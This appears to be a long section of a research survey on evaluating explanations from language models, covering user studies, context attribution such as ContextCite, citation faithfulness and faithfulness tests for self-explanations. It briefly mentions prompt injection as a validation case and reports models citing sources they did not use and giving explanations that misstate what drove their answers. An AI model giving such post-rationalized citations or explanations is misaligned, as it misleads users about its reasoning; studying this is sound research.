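The best result for explanations written by a language model comes from Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 university students with backgrounds in science and engineering ten difficult LSAT questions, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation written by an expert, or ChatGPT-5's probabilities for each option.

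| What students saw | Agreement with correct advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The formula gives a total of 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5% for the group that saw the model's explanations, and 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 48.5% for the group that saw only its answers. Of the 24-point gain from explanations, 16 points came from following more of the correct advice and 8 from correcting more of the wrong advice. The group that saw explanations was the only one to do better than ChatGPT-5's 60%, a score the answers-only group would have matched by copying every answer.

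That is a large effect, and compliance alone can't explain it because recovery rose too. But each group had only 20 students, and the recovery figures are 38 corrected answers out of 80, against 22 out of 80. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so it is hard to know how certain the recovery result is. No group answered the questions without AI, so we can't tell whether the AI's wrong answers misled students who would otherwise have been right.

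Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no such gain. They asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. For each task, three of the four groups also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

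Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they affected how often people followed the predictions. Only neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase, and the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off. When Marusich and colleagues looked at correct and incorrect predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on incorrect ones. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

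In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people catch errors that they could not find by solving the problem themselves. Each of the 125 participants, all high school graduates, judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it.

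| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that both persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong.

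Palod and colleagues also report *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, for those who saw arguments for and against. They attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge. That may be right, but the result contradicts their statement that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation.

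Explanations that gave arguments for and against were the only ones that clearly moved both acceptance rates in the right direction. But each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. The idea is promising but needs a larger trial.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the fact-checking study that forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false from two documents, which participants could open with a click and check for themselves. They then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group saw only the verdict and a percentage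 for the model's certainty.

Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The figures were 76% and 39% with explanations of the verdict, and 71% and 32% with explanations of uncertainty, but these differences between groups were not significant. (Choosing more research is not the same as recovery, since it does not show that someone knew the right verdict.)

A fifth trial, in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tested explanations trained to improve people's decisions. Participants had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone, 51.2% to 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation, and 63.8% with explanations trained on records of human decisions.

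Training the explanations on a language model's decisions instead of people's gave only 55.2%. With the untrained explanations, a language model standing in for a participant was right 76.4% of the time, while people were close to chance. A developer who tested explanations on simulated participants could therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

### Why the results conflict

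One likely reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains almost everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. If ChatGPT-5 misreads a condition, the reader may be able to see the mistake in its explanation. In the trial by Marusich and colleagues, the explanation could only give reasons why a student was likely to pass. A reader might find those reasons sensible but couldn't tell from them whether the student had passed.

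Cohen and colleagues also tested explanations on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Unaided students solved 24.6% of them, and students with AI support solved 53.5% to 60.5%. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities did not significantly improve scores over showing the AI's answer alone. With explanations by a language model, students corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 47.5% on the LSAT. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation is harder to compare with shapes than with text. But the puzzles also used a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the difference may not be due to the task alone.

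The effect also depends on which explanations people see. The expert explanations in the LSAT trial, which came from Bansal and colleagues, had much less effect than ChatGPT-5's in the same task. They were at most two sentences long, and the researcher who prepared them wrote plausible arguments even for wrong options. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, it was explaining its own answer, which may have left readers more clues to the mistake. If so, the expert explanations were a poor test of whether explanations can expose errors, although differences in length or detail could also account for the gap.

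An explanation also has to give people information they can use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two trials, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts were positive or negative. All three explanations in the deception trial reliably improved decisions. In the other trial, the explanations contained little information that people did not already have from the text and the AI's prediction. For example, highlighting "delicious" in a beer review adds little for someone who can read the review.

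Expertise can reduce the need for an explanation. In the exam trial, people who said they already knew the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly without an explanation, and no kind of explanation improved on that. Among people who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% without an explanation and 51.2% to 58.9% with one. The groups were small and based on people's own reports of what they knew. The results suggest that explanations help most when readers know enough to follow the argument but not enough to solve the problem themselves.

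Explanations do not always help professionals either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes a trial with dermatologists in which explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone. Having people judge without seeing the AI's advice, then combining their judgements with the AI's, improved accuracy by 3 points. Across several datasets, this approach beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance. Researchers who find that explanations help should therefore also check whether a simpler way of combining judgements would help more.

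Access to evidence could be why explanations did not increase over-reliance in the fact-checking study. All but three participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Some said they noticed errors when the explanation did not match the evidence. But every group had the documents, so the experiment could not measure their effect. That would require a group with explanations but no documents.

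### What people say helped

People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to whether they helped. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that when a rating rose from 4 to 5, the accuracy of participants' predictions changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. In the meal experiment, people preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, even though photographs of similar meals helped them more when the AI was wrong.

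The exam trial had a similar result. Participants said in 83.0% of cases that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, against 56.5% for the reasoning trace, even though a separate model wrote the argument after R1 had answered. But people who saw the trace correctly judged slightly more answers, 60.4% against 58.3%.

People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). The traces for wrong answers may have been harder to follow, so this does not show that unhelpful traces improve judgement. Still, people's feeling that they had understood the AI was a poor sign that its answer was correct.

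An explanation can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. In another experiment with the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked 27 students for an answer before any help, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

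People's ratings of explanations sometimes match how much the explanations help. In the LSAT trial, students rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and those explanations also helped them most. Only the accuracy figures distinguish this case from the visual puzzles, where explanations made students more confident but no more accurate.

In the fact-checking study, people rated explanations of the verdict 3.88 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 3.32 for the control text, although the explanations did not significantly change which verdicts they used. People who saw explanations read less, with 55% to 57% opening every document, compared with 83% of the control group. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations often gave people enough information to decide. Reading less may save time when an explanation summarises the evidence accurately, but people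 who read only the explanation cannot tell when it is inaccurate.

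## How are explanations of generated text and images tested?

Researchers test an explanation of a classifier by changing the input and watching the probability of one label, but generated text has no single label. Suppose a tester gives a language model a clinic's leaflet and asks when the clinic opens, and the model answers, "The clinic opens at nine." If the tester deletes a sentence from the leaflet and the model now writes "Doors open at 9 a.m.", the wording has changed but the answer has not. The model may also word its answer differently on a second run with the full leaflet, so a difference between two answers does not show that the deletion caused it.

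### Turning a text into a number

Attribution methods still need a number that can rise or fall. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several functions that turn a text into such a number and calls them *scalarizers*.

One option is the probability of the original text. The tester keeps the answer fixed, changes the prompt, and averages the log probability of each token in the answer:

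score = (1/ℓ) × the sum of log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the changed prompt, yₜ is the answer's t-th token, and ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer. The answer stays fixed, so random sampling cannot affect the score, but the tester must choose which answer to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response. This does not show whether the same words in the prompt matter for the other responses.

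Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities, so the tester has to generate a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original. Some scalarizers compare numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Others use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another.

Different ways of scoring the change in output can give opposite results. If deleting the opening hours leads the model to write "The clinic opens at eight", a similarity score may stay high because only one word has changed, while an entailment model should detect a contradiction. If deleting another sentence leads to "Doors open at 9 a.m.", the original wording may have become much less probable even though the meaning is the same. A probability score can therefore rate a sentence as important when it affects only the style.

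Monteiro Paes and colleagues found such differences when explaining news summaries. Two of the text-only scalarizers produced similar rankings of the article's parts, with an average correlation of 0.75, while rankings based on log probability clearly differed from the rest. In two of three tests, explanations generally scored best when the test used the same scalarizer as the explanation, so a developer can make a method look more faithful by choosing a matching test. The researchers recommend log probability where it is available because it did well in all three tests.

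In one study, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged which explanations better showed how a model had produced a summary. Most chose explanations from a similarity-based scalarizer over those based on log probability, and the paper suggests that explanations may sometimes be just as good when only the model's text output is available. That conclusion holds only for plausibility, because the participants could not see what had driven the model. The paper acknowledges that the study measured perception.

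### Strain on the three assumptions

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions behind deletion tests fail for language models. They focus on self-explanations, but most of their argument applies to any explanation that researchers test by changing the input.

The model assumption links identical predictions to identical reasoning. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so one pair of outputs is poor evidence about its reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues want testers to account for this variation rather than rely on single runs. Testers can avoid most of this problem by fixing the answer and computing the model's probability of producing it, but only for that answer.

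The prediction assumption is that a model making similar decisions on similar inputs is reasoning similarly. But trivial changes in wording can alter a language model's output, and even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower accuracy. Deleting text from a prompt changes both its form and its content, and the tester sees only the combined effect. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity to wording separately. For example, a tester could make several harmless edits to the clinic's leaflet. If those lower the score by 0.1 on average, a fall of 0.1 after deleting a sentence is not evidence that the sentence mattered.

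The linearity assumption treats the output as a sum of separate contributions from the input. But a model may not need the input at all, because it can answer from what training has stored in its weights. Models have continued to predict a sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed one. Damaged text can also make a model refuse to answer, a large change in output that may have little to do with the deleted words.

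If a language model gives the same answer after some words are deleted, it did not need those words, and an explanation that called them essential was wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues' conclusion that deletion tests are unreliable for language models therefore seems too strong. But the tests cannot show whether the model used the words when they were present.

### Attributing an answer to its sources

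Language models often answer from documents that a user supplies or a search system retrieves. *Context attribution* scores each part of these documents by its influence on the answer. The obvious method, leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time and records how much less probable the answer becomes.

Leave-one-out fails when sources repeat each other. If two sentences in the leaflet give the opening time, removing either one changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random groups of sentences instead, so that both copies are sometimes missing together. Their method has three steps:

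1. Remove a random selection of sentences, compute the probability of the original answer, and repeat, for example 32 times.
2. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a simple linear model better.
3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this number from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure, called Lasso, pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

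Pushing weights to zero works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences in the context. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues score the result in two ways. The *top-k log-probability drop* is how much the answer's log probability falls when the tester removes the k highest-scoring sources. It resembles comprehensiveness, and a larger drop is better. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) measures how well the sources' scores predict the effects of new random removals. The tester adds up the scores of the remaining sources after each removal, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities across all the removals.

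Suppose the leaflet has three sentences. Sentence A gives the opening time and has a score of 3, B says that reception takes calls from nine and has a score of 1, and C is about parking and has a score of 0. With the whole leaflet, the probability of the answer is 0.90. The tester tries four removals (all figures are invented):

| Sentences kept | Sum of their scores | Actual probability of the answer |
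|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.75 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 |

Removing the top source, A, lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so the top-1 drop is ln 0.90 − ln 0.30 = 1.10. Removing A and B gives a top-2 drop of 2.20. The sums and the probabilities are in the same order, so the LDS is 1. If the probabilities in the second and third rows were swapped, it would be 0.8. The LDS depends only on the order of the effects, not their size.

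Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and a measure of semantic similarity. Attention did nearly as well on one model but poorly on the other. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite on the same datasets. Its tests used Llama-3-8B, one of the two original models, and two newer models.

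A high score is weaker evidence for a method that resembles the test. ContextCite learns to predict the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how accurate such predictions are. Leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method for the top-1 drop. In the comparison by Trinh and colleagues, ContextCite usually had the best LDS, but on Qwen3-8B, one of the newer models, it scored worse on the top-1 drop than the method from *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates leave-one-out with less computation.

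Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the experimenters knew the cause of the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in the context take control of the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But such an instruction dominates the answer, so it is easier to identify than the sources of a summary that draws on several sentences.

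Explaining one statement in a longer answer is more complicated, because ContextCite computes the statement's probability given everything the model wrote before it. If the model has already written "nine" in its first sentence, it can repeat the time in its third without the leaflet, so the leaflet will get little credit for the third sentence. A related problem is that some methods add up the attributions for all output tokens as if each mattered equally. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence from token to token, including through the model's own earlier text.

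### Long prompts

The other obstacle is the amount of computation, because leave-one-out needs a model run for every source, and ContextCite has to fit a new model for every statement. MExGen, the framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by scoring whole sentences first, then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words and scoring those. It also limits how much text it changes at once, which keeps the altered prompts close to the original.

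One study compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts. It removed the words each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the output score fell. The best version of MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP in all five combinations of model and dataset, but its lead varied. It scored 14.7 against 10.7 on one set of news summaries and 61.2 against 59.4 on question answering. Practitioners in the study showed no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and the more detailed multi-level ones.

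Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that methods such as ContextCite have no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when sources interact. They proved that an algorithm can estimate all leave-one-out effects to within an error proportional to ε using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model evaluations, a number that depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt. The proof assumes that the effects of interactions shrink rapidly as more tokens are involved. The algorithm also needs access to the model's internals, because it partly suppresses tokens instead of deleting them, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run. Their experiments used a model with only about a billion parameters.

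### When the model already knows the answer

A model may have memorized what a source says, and the tester cannot delete that memory. Removing a document that says Berlin is the capital of Germany, for example, will hardly affect the model's answer about the capital.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by comparing four attribution methods before and after training models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each question came with six passages, three from that collection and three from outside it. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores shifted downwards for the three methods based on the answer's probability. Some of this change could be due to other effects of the training.

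They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model already knew. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. They had to invent the rule that converted scores into labels, so a different rule might do better.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model has learned the same fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead define attribution as identifying what caused the answer, so an answer from memory should get no source. By that definition, a low score for a supporting passage can be correct, but a reader may take it to mean that the passage is irrelevant and discard good evidence.

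Looking inside the model may help where deletion cannot. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. The paper calls for people to validate the labels because an automated procedure produced them.

### Citations that support a statement

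Many systems put citations in their answers. The usual approach, retrieval-augmented generation, finds relevant passages, adds them to the prompt, and instructs the model to cite them. Researchers then measure the recall and precision of the citations. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines *citation recall* as the percentage of sentences that follow from the passages they cite, and *citation precision* as the percentage of citations that help to support their sentence.

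Suppose an answer has two sentences. The first gives a clinic's opening time and cites the clinic's leaflet. The second says the clinic closes on Sundays and cites both the leaflet and a notice about parking. If the leaflet contains both facts, recall is 100%, because both sentences have support. Precision is 67%, because one of the three citations, the parking notice, is useless.

An entailment model usually makes these judgements. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), one agreed with human annotators 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The model could not recognise partial support, so the annotators found about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant to be useful. Later work, reviewed in the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), replaces the entailment model with an LLM judge or splits sentences into single claims.

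A citation can name the right document but point to the wrong part of it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scores both whether citations identify the right documents and whether they identify the exact text. In one comparison with a Qwen model, the exact-text score rose from 6.2 to 24.2 out of 100, while the document score fell from 58.1 to 49.3. The evidence can therefore be hard for a reader to find even when the document score is high.

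### Citations the model did not use

Precision and recall compare the answer with the cited text, so they cannot show whether the model used that text. A model that knows Germany's capital can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization*. They call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

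In one experiment, researchers tested Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. They took a few words from an answer, added them to a document that the model had not cited for those words, and ran the model again. The added words carry no new information, so a faithful citation should not change. When the new answer repeated the original words, the model cited the altered document for them 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

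In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that sentence to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

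When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in uncited passages, the citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero. The control matters more for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited the altered document in 79% to 90% of these cases, but it had cited all of these documents before the change. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

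The studies used different models, planted words and scoring rules, so the drop from 57% to about 14% does not show that citations have become more faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None had more faithful citations, and one scored 3 percentage points lower on the web questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the agents had to use five fixed passages instead of searching for themselves.

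Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the planting test. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, that passage contains the claim, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not where the answer came from, since the answer stays the same and the original article is still available. Finding the source would require altering or removing the cited article to see whether the answer changes, and even then the model could still give the same answer from memory.

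van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B instead. They ran it on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the internal activity from one run into the other. This technique, *activation patching*, shows which parts affect whether the model starts a citation. An important signal came from a name, such as "Uganda", that appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation at the point of the answer was not among the strongest influences, as one would expect if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document.

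Strengthening the identified components led the model to supply more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed. This is good evidence that those components influence citing, but weaker evidence that the citations are unfaithful, because a matching name is a sensible sign that a one-sentence document about Uganda is relevant. For now, a citation is best treated as a place to check a claim. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' reasoning on legal tasks, similarly cautions against taking legal citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

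### Heat maps for generated images

Most image generators that work from a prompt are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, with the prompt guiding each step. In a widely used design, the words influence the picture through *cross-attention*, which *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) writes as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q holds a list of numbers for each location in the image, K holds one for each word, and d is the length of each list. The result is a weight for every pair of location and word. The weights at each location add to 1, so the weight for "dog" can rise simply because the weight for another word has fallen.

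Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combine these weights across the network's layers and all the steps to make a heat map for each word. For the prompt "a dog in the snow", the map for "dog" shows where that word received the most weight. Newer methods are meant to sharpen the maps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores the network's attention components by their relevance to a concept instead of averaging them all. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, take maps from a different part of the attention layers in newer generators.

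Researchers often score such maps by how much they overlap with outlines of objects. Tang and colleagues did this for nouns and asked people to rate the maps for other words. ConceptAttention scored higher than 11 other methods on a standard set of outlined photographs. If the outline is meant to show where the word "dog" should have had its effect, the overlap measures plausibility, as it did for the huskies and wolves. If the word also led the generator to add paw prints in the snow, a faithful map would highlight them and lose points for it. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that attention maps are not ground-truth object masks. When the task is to find objects in photographs, the same overlap measures the maps' usefulness.

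Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires intervening on the generator. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing technique, changes the model's attention maps so that a user can alter the prompt while keeping the picture's layout. Its success is evidence that attention affects where things appear, but it doesn't show that a heat map averaged over all the generation steps is an accurate summary for a particular image.

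A more direct test would generate the image again from the same starting noise while suppressing attention to "dog" in the highlighted region, then do the same with a random region of equal size. If the map is faithful, the dog should change more when attention is suppressed in the highlighted region. The noise has to stay the same because different noise would itself change the picture. Suppressing attention, like deleting pixels, may put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the comparison with the random region matters more than the size of either change.

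*DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying image generators, supports interventions of this kind and lists several measures of the result, which are not interchangeable. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to people, so a tester could apply it separately inside and outside the highlighted region. CLIP alignment measures how well an image matches its prompt, so it could stay high if the dog moved to another part of the picture. FID compares whole collections of images, so it cannot show whether the heat map for a single image was right.

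## Does a model's own explanation match what drives its answer?

Self-explanations are the easiest kind to get, since any chatbot will write one on request. They are hard to test because they are written in ordinary sentences, which don't score each part of the input and can mention things that aren't in it. Researchers usually change the input, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the explanation mentions. The first tests changed single words, while later ones changed whole concepts or checked whether another model could use the explanation to predict answers to new questions.

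### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the *counterfactual test*, which has three steps:

1. Record the model's answer to a question.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the question and run the model again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the insertion. If it does not, count the explanation as unfaithful.

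In one example, a model reads about a musician in a black suit and must decide whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from the description, contradicts it, or neither. It answers "neither". When the testers insert "blue" before "suit", the model switches to "contradicts", which makes sense because the suit is black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue", so it fails the test.

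The testers used versions of T5-base, a small language model, trained to give an answer and explain it. For each input, they tried 16 random adjectives or adverbs and 16 insertions from a second model trained to find words that change the answer. They found at least one insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 31% to 37% of sentence pairs like the one above, and for 49% to 59% of common-sense questions. Trying more insertions would find more of these failures, so the figures shouldn't be read as rates of unfaithfulness.

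An insertion can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues assume that this is rare and argue that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway, since adding it changed the answer. This is reasonable for "blue" but less so for some other words. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, describe a model that was unsure whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. When they described a nearby building as "greyish", the model became 94% sure that he was. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so it failed the test. An explanation that cited "greyish" would have passed, but it would have baffled most readers.

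Atanasova and colleagues also tested explanations by turning them into new inputs. One model explained a "neither" answer with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". It answered that the second follows from the first, which contradicts its explanation. This test depends on explanations that follow a fixed pattern, and the researchers could build new inputs for fewer than half of the sentence pairs.

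The main weakness of the insertion test is that it never penalises an explanation for including too much, so a model that copies the entire question into its explanation will always pass.

### Comparing what influences the answer and the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) raises the more basic objection that such tests only compare a model's outputs with each other, and so measure *self-consistency*. A model could use one internal process to answer and another to explain, and the two outputs might still agree.

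Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no insertions. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input token raises or lowers the probability of the answer. It then estimates how much each input token affects the probability of each explanation token, and averages the results over the explanation. This gives two lists of contributions, one for the answer and one for the explanation. CC-SHAP scales each list so that the sizes of its contributions add to 1, then computes the cosine similarity between the lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions.

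Suppose a language model refuses a loan, and the contributions to its answer are 0.7 for the loan amount, 0.2 for renting and 0.1 for the applicant's age. If the contributions to its explanation are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If the model instead draws mostly on age when it writes the explanation, so that the contributions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, CC-SHAP is 0.33.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On the three tasks in their main results, average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25, so the input influenced the answers and the explanations in quite different ways. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly scored higher than the versions without chat training, and scores showed no trend with model size.

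However, a low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. "Your age made no difference" may be true, but a model has to use the applicant's age to write it, which lowers the score. CC-SHAP also does not measure what the explanation means. If the amount influenced both the answer and the explanation, the score can be high even if the explanation wrongly says the amount helped the applicant.

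Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency, and they consider measuring faithfulness an unsolved problem. They are right that none of these tests reveals the model's internal process. But the insertion test does more than compare two texts, because the tester changes the input and observes the effect on the answer. That is relevant evidence for an applicant who wants to know which facts on a form affected a decision.

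Whether a model's explanation passes as faithful depends heavily on the test. On the same sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B's pass rate ranged from 1% to 65% across tests, some of which used misleading hints or corrupted reasoning. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that all the faithfulness tests they tried, including CC-SHAP and word insertion, often did no better than chance at recognising the more faithful of two explanations.

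### Mentioning what matters and leaving out what doesn't

In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) kept the insertions but changed the scoring. They argue that a useful explanation mentions words that affected the answer more often than words that did not. Their *correlational counterfactual test* therefore includes insertions that left the answer unchanged and measures the correlation between an insertion's effect and whether the explanation mentions it.

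The binary version, from the 2025 paper, records only whether the answer changed. Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer changed** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Answer stayed the same** | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The correlation is

(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36

The original insertion test uses only the first row and gives 12 out of 20, or 60%.

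Suppose the model repeats most of each question in its explanation, and so mentions 90% of all insertions. That is 18 of the 20 that changed the answer and 72 of the 80 that did not. The score on the original test rises to 90%, but the top of the fraction is now 18 × 8 − 2 × 72 = 0, so the correlation is zero. If the model mentions every insertion, the formula becomes 0/0 and the correlation is undefined, because the mentions never vary. Siegel and colleagues proved that a model's expected correlation cannot be above zero unless its mentions depend in some way on which insertions mattered.

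The 2024 version of the test also measures how much an insertion changes the model's probabilities. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 1% to 49% may leave the top answer the same, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% may change the answer. The original test would count only the second, even though the first effect is much bigger. Many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, but the binary version accounted for 92% of the variation in the full version's scores across models and settings.

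The two kinds of scoring can give opposite results. These are for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Answer-changing words not mentioned (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Finding the nonsensical sentence | 70.0% | 0.172 |

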